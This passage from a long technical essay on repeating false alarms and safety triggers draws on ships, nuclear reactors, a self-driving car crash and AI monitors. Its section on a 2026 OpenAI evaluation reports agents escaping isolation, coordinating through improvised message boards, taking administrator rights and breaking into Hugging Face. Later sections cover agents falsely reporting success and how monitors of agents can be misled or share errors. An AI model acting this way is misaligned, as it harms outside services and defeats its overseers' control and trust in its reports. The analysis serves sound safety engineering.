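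As one cruise ship left port, observers on its bridge or in its control room saw 42 alarms. The officer on watch silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The log contained 106 alarms for the same period. Some of the 64 that the observers missed had sounded at the same time as another alarm. Others made no sound because the officer had silenced the same alarms earlier but never acknowledged them. The officer had in effect bypassed those alarms, perhaps without meaning to.

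If staff estimate far fewer alarms than the log contains, that is therefore a sign that they are missing individual faults because there are so many alarms. Staff who believe they get 22 alarms an hour when the log contains 105 have not noticed most of them, and can't be expected to spot that one has a new cause.

Frequent alarms also wear people out. On ships that let engineers sleep while the engine room runs unattended, alarms interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An engineer woken several times by false alarms is less able to diagnose the fault behind them the next day.

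On average, a ship's ten most frequent alarms accounted for nearly 39% of its total, so a crew can eliminate many alarms by correcting a few faults. On the ship with the 21% reduction, a second round of work removed the equivalent of another 121,600 alarms over six months. These totals are extrapolated from early results, so they hold only if the repairs last. Lloyd's Register also sells advice on alarm management, which gives it an interest in showing that the method works. But another cruise ship cut its alarms by 32% in the first week, and a shipowner can check such a claim by counting alarms before and after the work.

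A list of the most frequent alarms won't include every important fault. If the top ten alarms on the ship with 105 alarms an hour made up the average share of the total, each would sound about 100 times a day. A safety trigger that gave one false alarm a day would rank far below them, even if it stopped an engine each time. After reducing the frequent alarms, the crew should separately review those with serious consequences, including rare ones. New Atlas describes a ship that nearly ran aground in 2019 because its distracted crew overlooked a depth alarm.

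### The report leaves out the key symptom

A report can be accurate but omit the detail that would identify the fault, as happened at Grand Gulf, a boiling water reactor in Mississippi. The 2016 blog post *One wonders how long the NRC was seeing this?* reprints part of an NRC inspection report on the plant.

The case concerned the reactor core isolation cooling system, a steam-driven pump that can supply water when the normal supply fails. A trigger cuts off the pump's steam if instruments indicate a problem such as a broken pipe. Before the trigger fired, the signals in its transmitter logic had been oscillating slightly. Operators walked along the control panels several times to check the readings, but did not recognise the oscillations as abnormal or realise that they could set off the trigger. When it fired, the backup pump became unavailable.

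About six hours later, maintenance staff refilled and vented the flow transmitter's lines and returned the system to service. The repair suggests the trigger had responded to a bad measurement rather than a leak. That would make the activation spurious, though the NRC's summary doesn't use that term.

A report containing only "steam supply isolated, transmitter vented, system restored" would be accurate but would omit the oscillations, the one symptom the next crew could have used to prevent another isolation. At Millstone 3, by contrast, staff recorded useful symptoms but closed the reports without connecting those symptoms to the pump's trips.

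The sign of this cause is that the reports describe the trigger's action in detail but barely cover the minutes before it. Interviews can reveal what is missing. If an operator remembers a flickering needle or an odd noise that the report omits, the investigator should add it and ask the other crews whether they noticed the same thing.

### Nobody owns the fault

Grand Gulf also had a repeating fault that staff reported properly. The plant's electro-hydraulic control system adjusts the valves that let steam into the turbine. Lochbaum (2017) reports in *Grand Gulf* that the system had moved these valves unexpectedly eight times in three years. Operators wrote a report on the problems, but nobody investigated the cause. These were control faults rather than false alarms, but they went through the same kind of reporting system, and they show that a fault can be reported and still go uncorrected.

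On 17 June 2016, operators lowered the reactor's power to about 65% to test another set of turbine valves. The control system opened its own valves too far and then closed them too far. In a boiling water reactor, these movements affect power as well as pressure. When pressure falls, more steam bubbles form in the core, which leaves less liquid water to slow down neutrons, and the chain reaction weakens. When pressure rises, the bubbles collapse and the chain reaction strengthens.

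Power swung between 63% and 76% for about 40 minutes while staff tried to solve the problem. They should have shut the reactor down by hand, because a rule adopted after a 1988 event at another plant required boiling water reactors to be shut down promptly when power oscillated by 10% or more. An automatic trigger eventually detected the swings and tripped the reactor, responding correctly to a real demand.

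Lochbaum criticises both the maintenance staff, who could have acted on the reports, and the operators, who could have insisted on a repair instead of filing another report. Each department seemed to have done its job, since the operators had reported the fault and the maintenance department had the reports. But reporting a fault doesn't give anyone the duty, money or time to find its cause.

Shift work makes known false alarms even less likely to be corrected. If a plant has, say, five crews, eight faults in three years amount to one or two per crew, so every crew could honestly regard the fault as an occasional nuisance.

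Ownership was still a problem after the trip. On 3 July, managers wrote an instruction that set limits for future power swings and the actions to take if the reactor exceeded them. NRC inspectors found that the managers had not passed these limits on to the operators on shift, the only people who could act on them in time.

By then the reactor had tripped again. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 25, 2016* (2016) records an automatic trip that afternoon. According to the notice, as reprinted by the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2016), turbine control valves had closed unexpectedly while operators were raising power. The same valves were involved on both days, but this does not prove that the same fault caused both trips.

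The NRC's response concentrated on how operators had dealt with events. Its quarterly inspection report had four findings, including one for the missing procedure and one for the limits that managers had not passed on. The NRC (2016) announced a special inspection in October, and Lochbaum lists three violations from it, all about events in September. None of these findings or violations was for leaving the control fault uncorrected for three years. A plant manager who worked only from the NRC's list could have improved training and procedures without fixing the fault.

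When no one is assigned to fix a fault, it usually has several open, unlinked reports from different people. The remedy is to combine the reports and assign them to one person who can approve the work. A deadline helps only if missing it brings the matter to someone more senior.

### A harmless outcome looks like proof of safety

The Grand Gulf reactor had a half scram in 2015 during the same kind of testing that went wrong there in June 2016. The protection system of a boiling water reactor has two halves, and both must trip to insert all the control rods. Only one half tripped in 2015, so the reactor kept running.

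That event could have led the plant to notice that operators had no procedure for a pressure control system failure during a test. NRC inspectors found that the plant missed this gap in 2015, and operators still had no procedure when the system failed in 2016. The inspectors do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a half scram leaves little to repair or explain, since staff can reset it and the reactor keeps running.

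A run of harmless events is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each event has the same independent chance of causing harm, the probability of eight harmless ones in a row falls below 5% only when that chance is greater than about 31%. Eight harmless events therefore can't rule out a fault that would cause harm one time in four. They may also have been harmless because of conditions that won't always apply, such as low power, good weather or an experienced operator nearby.

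People also mistake a safe outcome for sound equipment. After the June 2016 trip, a report could accurately say that the protection system had worked and that no fuel was damaged. This is reassuring about the protection system, but the control system had failed again, which used up one layer of defence.

The reason staff give for closing a report can show that a fault was left uncorrected. "No impact on operation" and "system responded as designed" describe what happened afterwards, not the cause. Before accepting either reason, a reviewer should ask what would have happened at full power, or with one other channel already out of service. If the result would have been an accident or an unnecessary shutdown, the fault needs an investigation even though nobody was hurt.

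### OpenAI's alerts, May to July 2026

Staff can also leave a problem uncorrected when the alarms are true. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents find and exploit security flaws when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated from the internet, and it ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

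OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to compare what staff knew at each point with what investigators discovered later.

| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI reports no decision to stop the work. | Agents had used information from the board to help them reach the internet. |
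| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, where agents were using a message board and a route through the internal network. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. | Agents had gained administrator rights on an internal server the day before. |
| 5 July | A new alert followed the server's failure. Responders found that someone or something had taken control of it. | They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and added restrictions. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. | Agents built a new message board on 8 July and found another way to the internet. |
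| 19–20 July | Staff detected more suspicious activity and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in of 11–13 July. | They told Hugging Face and began containment. | Agents had also entered another outside service. |

The alert of 27 June was justified, because the monitoring tool had detected activity that was real and dangerous. Responders correctly identified its source but then mistakenly let the run continue.

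An evaluation of hacking skill will produce activity that looks like hacking, so "it's only the test" was a plausible explanation, but it didn't establish that the agents had stayed within the test. Responders already knew that the agents had improvised a way to communicate and were using a server as a route through the network. That knowledge was a good reason to pause the run until someone established how far the agents could go. A pause would have delayed the evaluation, but continuing risked a much larger loss.

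Other criticisms do depend on hindsight. The responders of 27 June found evidence only on 5 July that agents had taken administrator rights on 26 June, so they apparently did not know about it when they responded. They also could not have known about the flaw that agents would use from 8 July to reach the internet.

Information that one group had did not reach another. The internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI states that while staff repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They restarted the evaluations after correcting the server's known weaknesses, but did not address the agents' habit of working together. Similarly, at Grand Gulf, several people had each seen part of a repeating fault, and nobody was responsible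 for the whole.

It is uncertain whether stopping the run on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face. It could have ended the agents' control of the server about eight days earlier. But the later break-in relied on a different flaw, and the model mainly responsible had trained while the message board was available. A pause would have helped most if it had led to a wider investigation. OpenAI writes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. Axios's headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, is closer to the evidence, although the article opens by saying that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

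OpenAI's account does not show that earlier false alarms had made the responders careless. To test that explanation, investigators would need to know how many alerts from similar evaluations the on-call staff had handled, and how many had been harmless. OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response. This should help if it gives one person the authority to stop a run and ensures that whoever answers the alert in June sees an observation from May.

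## Choosing the correction

Someone with the time and authority to correct a repeating false alarm has at least eight options. The table lists them in the order people should normally try them.

| Correction | Cause it suits | Effect on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair the faulty part | A broken component, bad connection or wrong procedure | None, or fewer |
| 2. Improve the measurement | A sensor or classifier that can't tell the hazard from something harmless | Usually fewer |
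| 3. Require agreement between channels | Unrelated faults in single channels | Depends on how many channels must agree |
| 4. Add a delay or filter | False signals that are shorter than any real demand | More, if the hazard develops quickly |
| 5. Use limits that depend on context | Readings that are dangerous in one situation and normal in another | More, if the system misjudges the context |
| 6. Soften the action | False alarms that do harm mainly through the action they start | Same detection, but the weaker response may fail |
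| 7. Move the threshold | A limit stricter than the hazard requires | More, or at best the same |
| 8. Retire the trigger | A hazard that has gone, or that another safeguard covers | The trigger no longer catches any demand |

The first two corrections can reduce false alarms and misses together. Most of the others reduce false alarms but add some risk of misses. The order is only a default, since a third channel on a reactor may cost far more than a short filter. Moving a threshold is often the easiest change, so staff who choose it first should write down why the earlier options would not work.

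### Repairs inside and outside the trigger

Repair suits most spurious activations. At Waterford the fault was in one resistor, and a new threshold would have left it there.

The faulty part may also be in the process the trigger protects. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) wrote the study *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* for Idaho National Laboratory. They searched reports of the 383 reactor trips at US plants between January 2007 and July 2012 and selected 96 that a better system or procedure might have prevented, so their figures don't describe trips in general. Six systems accounted for most of the 96.

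| System | Trips | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control | 26 | Electronic failure (22) |
| Reactor protection | 16 | Electronic failure (7) |
| Main feedwater pump turbines | 11 | Electronic failure (4) |
| Feedwater regulating valves | 10 | Air supply failure (8) |
| Condensate system | 7 | Electronic failure or wrong procedure (2 each) |
| Main feedwater pumps | 7 | Pump failure (3) |

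More than half of the selected trips came from the feedwater equipment. Many of these were probably not false alarms, because the water level really changes when feedwater control fails, and the reactor may need to shut down. Changing the water-level threshold would therefore be the wrong correction. Quinn and colleagues instead proposed a second electronic controller for each feedwater valve, electric valve positioners to replace air-driven ones, and controls that automatically lower the reactor's power when a feedwater pump stops. These changes reduce how often the trigger is needed without changing its sensitivity.

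If every part works and the trigger still confuses the hazard with something harmless, it needs better information. An AI monitor that sees only a command to delete a folder can't distinguish temporary files from customer records. It could if it also received the user's instruction and a list of the folder's contents. Changing the threshold would only trade false alarms for missed hazards, or the reverse, whereas the extra information could reduce both. That information needs protection, because an agent that could alter the list could mislead the monitor.

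### Requiring channels to agree

A trigger with several channels can wait until two or more of them agree, which engineers call voting. This suits spurious signals that arise separately in each channel. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for the common arrangements. In the simplest case, where nothing affects two channels at once, they are:

| Channels needed to fire | Spurious trips a year | Chance of missing a demand |
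|---|---|---|
| The only channel | λ | dT / 2 |
| Either of two | 2λ | (dT)² / 3 |
| Both of two | 2λ²R | dT |
| Two of three | 6λ²R | (dT)² |

Here λ is the number of spurious signals per channel per year, R is the repair time in years, d is the rate at which each channel develops hidden faults that would keep it from responding, and T is the time between the tests that reveal those faults.

The two-of-three formula for spurious trips multiplies the rate of first false signals by the chance that a second follows in time to fire the trigger. Any of the three channels can give the first false signal, so first signals arrive at a rate of 3λ. The trigger fires if either of the other two channels gives a false signal before technicians have repaired the first, and the chance of that is about 2λR. The product is 6λ²R. The single-channel formula for misses uses half the test interval because a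 hidden fault starts, on average, halfway between two tests and lasts until the next one.

Suppose each channel gives 0.1 spurious signals a year and takes 72 hours to repair, so R is 72/8,760, or about 0.0082. A single channel gives 0.1 spurious trips a year, or one every ten years. Either-of-two gives 0.2, because either channel can cause a trip. Two-of-three gives about 0.0005, or one every 2,000 years.

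Voting can make misses more or less likely. Suppose d is 0.02 a year and technicians test the channels annually. One channel then misses 1% of demands. Either-of-two voting misses only 0.013%, but it doubles the spurious trips. Both-of-two almost eliminates spurious trips but misses 2%, since a hidden fault in either channel disables the trigger. Two-of-three misses 0.04% and also produces fewer spurious trips than a single channel, which helps explain why designers like it.

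### Shared causes and hidden faults

These figures are too good if one cause can affect several channels. The usual correction assumes that a fraction β of each channel's faults strike every channel together. For two-of-three voting, the formulas become:

spurious trips = 6((1 − β)λ)²R + βλ

chance of a miss = ((1 − β)dT)² + βdT / 2

If β is only 5%, spurious trips rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0054 a year. The last term alone contributes 0.005, ten times the original total, and faster repairs or more channels of the same kind would not reduce it. The chance of a miss roughly doubles, to 0.09%. β may differ between spurious signals and misses. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a stuck actuator, which can stop a valve from closing but can't close it by mistake.

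The slides also describe alarms that voting can't prevent, such as a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. Three identical detectors facing the same flame will probably all respond. The welder's flame is real, so the activation is unneeded rather than spurious, and the remedy is better measurement or a limit that allows for welding.

The formula's repair time also assumes somebody notices the first false signal. Quinn and colleagues found that five of the 16 protection-system trips involved a channel or circuit that had already tripped without anyone knowing. If false signals in the example went unnoticed until the annual test, two-of-three voting would give about 0.026 spurious trips a year, roughly 50 times as many as with prompt repair.

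Testing creates another weakness, as in the sample reactor record. With one channel in its tripped state, two-of-four logic becomes one-of-three, and two-of-three becomes one-of-two, so a single false signal from another channel can cause a trip. This happened at the Braidwood plant in Illinois in 2009, when one channel spiked momentarily during a test of another. Investigators could not explain the spike and blamed the trip on the practice of testing in the tripped state.

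Suppose each of the three channels in the worked example spends eight hours a year in this state. During those 24 hours combined, the other two channels would give spurious trips at a rate of 0.2 a year, which adds about 0.00055 trips, slightly more than the total for the rest of the year. This is consistent with the Idaho study, in which 15 of the 16 protection-system trips happened during testing or maintenance.

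Quinn and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce these trips:

- An automatic display could show that half of a trip condition already exists, so technicians can repair it before they test another channel.
- Software could control which channels are out of service and prevent work on two at once.
- Plants could test less often if a risk analysis supports it.

The display is the most attractive option because it reduces spurious trips without making misses more likely. Testing less often does make misses more likely. In the example with 5% shared faults, testing every two years instead of every year would raise the chance of a miss from 0.09% to about 0.24%.

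Many plants can also bypass a channel during a test instead of tripping it. With two-of-three voting, both remaining channels must then respond, so the trigger is about 50 times as likely to miss a demand during the test (ignoring shared faults). If channels are bypassed for a total of 24 hours a year, the average chance of a miss rises by only about 13%, which may be worthwhile if staff reliably remove the bypass afterwards.

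### Whether several AI monitors are independent

A company could also run several AI monitors and block an action only if they all flag it. This works as well as the formulas suggest only if the monitors' mistakes are independent, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. If the average correlation between the models' errors is φ, then k models carry about as much information as

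k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two similar tests the best model beat the panel.

Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But studies of other tasks also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and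 also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text and went through similar training on human feedback. None of these studies measured monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI agents, so the correlation between those monitors' errors could be higher or lower.

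Even a moderate correlation would remove most of the benefit. Take the monitor from the first worked example, which wrongly flags 0.1% of safe sessions and catches 95% of dangerous ones. A second monitor with the same error rates joins it, and the company acts only when both flag a session. If f is each monitor's false-alarm rate, the chance that both wrongly flag the same safe session is

f² + φf(1 − f)

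The number of false flags per million sessions would fall from 1,000 to one if the monitors' errors were independent, but only to about 390 if the errors had a correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, misses would rise from five of the 100 dangerous sessions to about eight. Precision would improve from 9% to 19%, which is useful but far below the 99% that independent monitors would achieve.

A developer can measure the correlation by running both monitors on the same labelled cases and counting the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the most accurate commercial models it tested. Mixing such models with ones that anyone can download gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. A check that doesn't rely on a language model's interpretation, such as a fixed rule that reads the database's own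 log, may be more independent still.

### Delays and filters

A delay makes the trigger wait until a signal has lasted for a set time, and a filter smooths out brief changes. Both suit short spikes. In the sample reactor record, the false reading lasted 0.2 seconds, so a half-second delay would have prevented that trip. A delay would not help with a failed part that gives a steady false signal.

A delay is safe only if

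delay + time for the action to work < time from detection to harm

The time on the right has to be that of the fastest credible hazard, since an average would not cover the fastest ones. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows what can happen when this condition fails. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second when it detected an emergency. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take control if necessary. The car did not alert the operator when the wait began.

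| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time. |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an imminent collision and began the one-second wait. The car was travelling at 43 mph. |
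| 0.2 | The wait ended. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |

The delay used up most of the remaining time, but removing it alone would probably not have saved her. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake, and the software would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Without the delay, it would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently a second earlier. Police estimated that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road, but the software's limit was 0.71 g. On a rough calculation, braking at 0.92 g from 1.2 seconds before impact, when the delay began, could have stopped the car or at least halved its speed.

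Uber relied on the operator to cover the delay, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision avoidance during tests. A company that adds a delay should check that the backup works and alert any human backup when the delay starts.

Better measurement would have addressed the problem earlier. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but couldn't predict her path, partly because the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions. It also allowed the car to brake as hard as it could to make a collision less severe.

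A delay in one system can also set off a trigger in another. In 1977, engineers at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina fitted dampers to smooth the flow readings for the pumps that feed the reactor. According to Quinn and colleagues, the dampers delayed a low-flow signal during an event in 2010. The pump controls responded late, the water level fell too far, and the reactor tripped automatically. Before adding a delay or filter, engineers should trace every system that uses the signal and test them together.

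### Limits that depend on context

Some readings are dangerous in one situation and normal in another. A low blood-oxygen reading may be an emergency for one patient but normal for another with chronic lung disease. A limit that accounts for such differences can prevent unnecessary activations, but the designers have to choose carefully which context it uses.

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sorting readings from patients' home blood-pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. The first used fixed limits, the second compared each reading with the same patient's previous 30 days, and the third was an AI agent that looked up the patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and other records. At least two of three clinicians had agreed on the urgency of 467 readings, and had judged that 104 of these needed action within a day.

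| Method | Readings marked urgent or worse | Urgent cases caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 250 (53.5%) | 102 (98.1%) | 148 | 40.8% |
| Limits from the patient's own last 30 days | 41 (8.8%) | 19 (18.3%) | 22 | 46.3% |
| AI agent reading the patient's record | 144 (30.8%) | 92 (88.5%) | 52 | 63.9% |

The personal limits produced few false alerts, but they missed 85 of the 104 urgent cases. Patients who had been unwell for weeks had abnormal readings throughout the 30 days, so the method treated those readings as normal. Any limit that adjusts itself to recent data has this weakness. An AI monitor that learned what was normal from an agent's past week could likewise fail to flag forbidden behaviour that the agent had repeated every day.

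The agent used other context as well as the readings. Compared with the fixed limits, it avoided 96 false alerts but missed ten more urgent cases. That is worthwhile only if a missed case does less harm than about ten needless reviews. Missing a dangerously ill patient clearly does more harm than that, but the agent correctly labelled 23 of the 24 emergencies, so at most one of its 12 misses was an emergency. A clinic could keep fixed limits for the most extreme readings and use the agent for the rest.

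The study was retrospective, so nobody treated a patient differently because of the agent, and the study can't show whether patients would have done better. Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the agent. The standard of comparison was also uncertain, because two clinicians agreed on how urgent a reading was only about 60% of the time. The failure of the personal limits is probably the firmer result, since disagreements among clinicians could hardly explain 85 misses out of 104.

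### Softer actions, new thresholds and retirement

Making the triggered action milder is a suitable correction when most of the harm from false alarms comes from the action itself, such as shutting down a power station. Some reactors made by Combustion Engineering respond to a sudden loss of electrical load with what Quinn and colleagues describe as a partial trip, which cuts power quickly without shutting the reactor down. A full trip would typically take the unit out of service for about two days. The partial trip works only if the plant can get rid of enough steam, so the full trip has to remain available as a backup.

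An AI agent's monitor can ask the user for permission instead of blocking an action, but stopping the action then also depends on the user's answer. If the monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions and users refuse 60% of those it shows them, together they stop only 57%. Asking permission is therefore more suitable for reversible actions, such as moving files to a recoverable folder, than for permanent deletion.

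Moving the threshold is a suitable correction for unneeded activations when the old limit was stricter than the hazard requires. The lowest permitted overspeed setting at Millstone would have been too strict in this way. Loosening a limit can't make the trigger detect demands it used to miss, although people may respond better to the alerts that remain. The next section covers the evidence needed to show that a new threshold is safe.

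Retirement comes last because the system will then miss every demand that only this trigger would have caught. It is suitable when the hazard no longer exists or other safeguards cover it well enough, either of which needs separate proof (discussed in a later section). A bypass that nobody plans to remove causes the same misses as retirement, usually without that proof. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips can lead operators to bypass a trigger permanently. A trigger that staff leave uncorrected may therefore end up retired in practice.

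### When to leave a known fault alone

Sometimes every available correction would do more harm than the fault. The NRC's *Issue 160*, from the early 1990s, evaluates equipment that started or moved by mistake when its instruments regained power. Three events at boiling water reactors had led NRC staff to fear that a false signal might open valves between the high-pressure reactor system and weaker pipes, or put too much pressure on a cold reactor vessel.

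The staff searched a database of more than 35,000 event reports and found 198 in which pumps or valves had actuated spuriously around a loss and return of power. Only eight involved the return of power itself. In six of the eight, the equipment had worked as designed, and the plants resolved the problem by correcting their test or maintenance procedures. None of the eight had come close to causing a serious accident. The search missed the three events that had prompted it, probably because a voltage surge had caused them rather than a power loss. The NRC still considered the search relevant.

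The NRC then estimated that eliminating the fault would reduce the frequency of core damage by at most 3.5 in ten million per reactor per year. This estimate was generous because it included the benefit of preventing a vessel-pressure accident in boiling water reactors, which were not vulnerable to one. At that rate, eliminating the fault in 111 reactors with about 24 years of operation left would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of preventing a single core-damage accident.

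| | NRC estimate |
|---|---|
| Radiation dose to the public avoided | 4,230 man-rem |
| Radiation dose to workers from installing and inspecting new equipment | 7,100 man-rem |
| Cost to industry and the NRC | $46.4 million |

A man-rem is a radiation dose of one rem to one person. On these figures, the correction would have exposed workers to more radiation than it would have spared the public, and it would have cost about $11,000 for each man-rem avoided. The NRC dropped the issue.

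The comparison of doses depends heavily on the assumption that each reactor would need an extra week of inspection every year. Installation accounted for only 1,000 man-rem of the workers' dose, and the inspections accounted for the rest. A design that needed no extra inspection would have avoided more radiation than it caused. The case for leaving the fault alone would then have rested on the cost of correcting it and the very small reduction in risk.

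The estimate also left out how false alarms affect operators, which had been the NRC's main worry about needless safety injections. This omission would be serious for an alarm that sounds every day, but it matters little here because the three original events amounted to about one per reactor every 200 years, far too few for operators to learn to ignore a signal.

When the NRC dropped the issue, it had already warned plants about the fault in 1990, and it knew roughly how often the fault occurred and what it could lead to. At Grand Gulf, by contrast, nobody had investigated why the turbine valves kept moving, so the plant had no comparable basis for waiting. An organisation that decides to leave a fault alone should record its estimate and the rate of false alarms it assumed, keep counting, and reopen the decision if the rate rises or a cheaper correction appears.

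## Evidence for recalibrating a trigger

Anyone who proposes to recalibrate a trigger claims that the new setting will remove false alarms and that it will still catch the demands that matter. Engineers can prove only the first claim from a log of false alarms. Suppose a trigger fires at a score of 70, they want to raise the threshold to 80, and the log contains 40 false alarms and no demands between those scores. The new setting would have prevented all 40. But demands are so rare that several years of records may contain none, so the next one could still score 75 and be missed.

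Evidence about demands takes more work to gather, and engineers often have to create the demands themselves. Before they start, they need to decide how many misses they would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let q be the chance that a case is dangerous, c the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a miss. If the trigger fires, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − q)c. If it stays silent, the expected cost is qL. It should therefore fire when qL > (1 − q)c, which is the same as

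q / (1 − q) > c / L

The left side is the odds of danger. The trigger should fire when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, L. The rule assumes that firing prevents the harm, so if firing works only half the time, L should be halved. The rule also ignores the cost of responding to a true alarm, which is usually small compared with the harm avoided.

Suppose an AI monitor scores a million agent sessions from 0 to 100, and 100 of the sessions are dangerous. A false alarm costs $50, mostly for a reviewer's time, and a miss costs $100,000. The monitor should therefore flag a session when the odds of danger are higher than 1 to 2,000. The last three columns of the table show which sessions to flag if a miss costs $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million.

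| Score | Sessions | Dangerous | Odds of danger | Miss costs $10,000 | Miss costs $100,000 | Miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 500 | 60 | 1 to 7 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 70–89 | 2,000 | 25 | 1 to 79 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 50–69 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 to 999 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| 30–49 | 50,000 | 4 | 1 to 12,499 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| 0–29 | 937,500 | 1 | 1 to 937,499 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

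At $100,000 per miss, the right threshold is 50, which flags 12,500 sessions and misses five dangerous ones. If the true cost is $10,000, the threshold should be 70, with 2,500 flags and 15 misses. If it is $1 million, the threshold should be 30, with 62,500 flags and one miss.

Few companies know the cost of losing a customer database to within a factor of ten, but they can still choose a threshold by averaging the plausible values of L, because the expected cost rises in proportion to L. If the three costs in the table are equally likely, the average is $370,000, the required odds are 1 to 7,400, and 50 is still the best threshold. The average is nearly four times the middle estimate because the highest cost raises it so much. Uncertainty about the cost of a miss is therefore usually a reason to lower the threshold.

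The odds also depend on the base rate. If dangerous sessions became ten times as common, the odds in each row would improve about tenfold, and a miss cost of $100,000 would justify a threshold of 30.

### What extra review costs

Real detectors rarely come with a table like the one above, but published recall and precision figures can serve the same purpose. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an AI agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund. Advani used 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service by agents from eight model families.

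Advani trained a small text classifier to rank runs by how likely they were to be false successes, so that people could review the highest-ranked ones. The first three columns below are Advani's results, and the others are calculated from them.

| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Precision | Reviews per 1,000 runs | False successes found | Extra reviews for each extra one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
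| 5% | 51% | 72% | 50 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 200 | 62 | 8.3 |

If a review costs $5, the first 50 reviews cost about $7 for each false success they find. The next 50 cost about $18 each, and the 100 after that about $42. A company that loses $30 from each undetected false success should therefore review 10% of its runs but not 20%. The average cost per false success found is only $16 at 20%, so a manager who relied on the average would review too many runs.

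These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 43% to 59% when the classifier flags 5% of runs, and from 63% to 80% when it flags 10%. The estimates also depend on the benchmark, where about 7% of the runs that claimed success had failed. If the share were 0.7% in a company's own traffic, finding each failure would take roughly ten times as much review.

Advani also reports that the best language model acting as a judge found only 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, compared with the classifier's 72%. That comparison overstates the classifier's lead. The judge's recall and precision are consistent only if nearly half of its test cases were false successes, in which case flagging 10% of the cases could find at most about a fifth of them. The classifier still leads on a fairer measure, which is how often a detector ranks a random false success above a random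 real one. This measure does not depend on the mix of cases. The classifier ranked the pair correctly about 83% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training, and the best judge did so 64% of the time.

### How many caught demands are enough

Once engineers have chosen a setting, they can test it on demands and count the misses. The best possible result is no misses at all, but its value depends on the number of tests. If the trigger misses a share m of demands, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is

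(1 − m)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the miss rate m is below 1%, engineers need enough test demands that a trigger with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. For n demands, this requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07. Engineers therefore need 299 test demands, and the trigger must catch every one.

| Demands tested, none missed | Miss rate that engineers can rule out with 95% confidence |
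|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

For small miss rates, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 tests. Engineers have to choose a test plan in advance, because a team that adds tests after each miss until the trigger passes will accept bad triggers more than 5% of the time.

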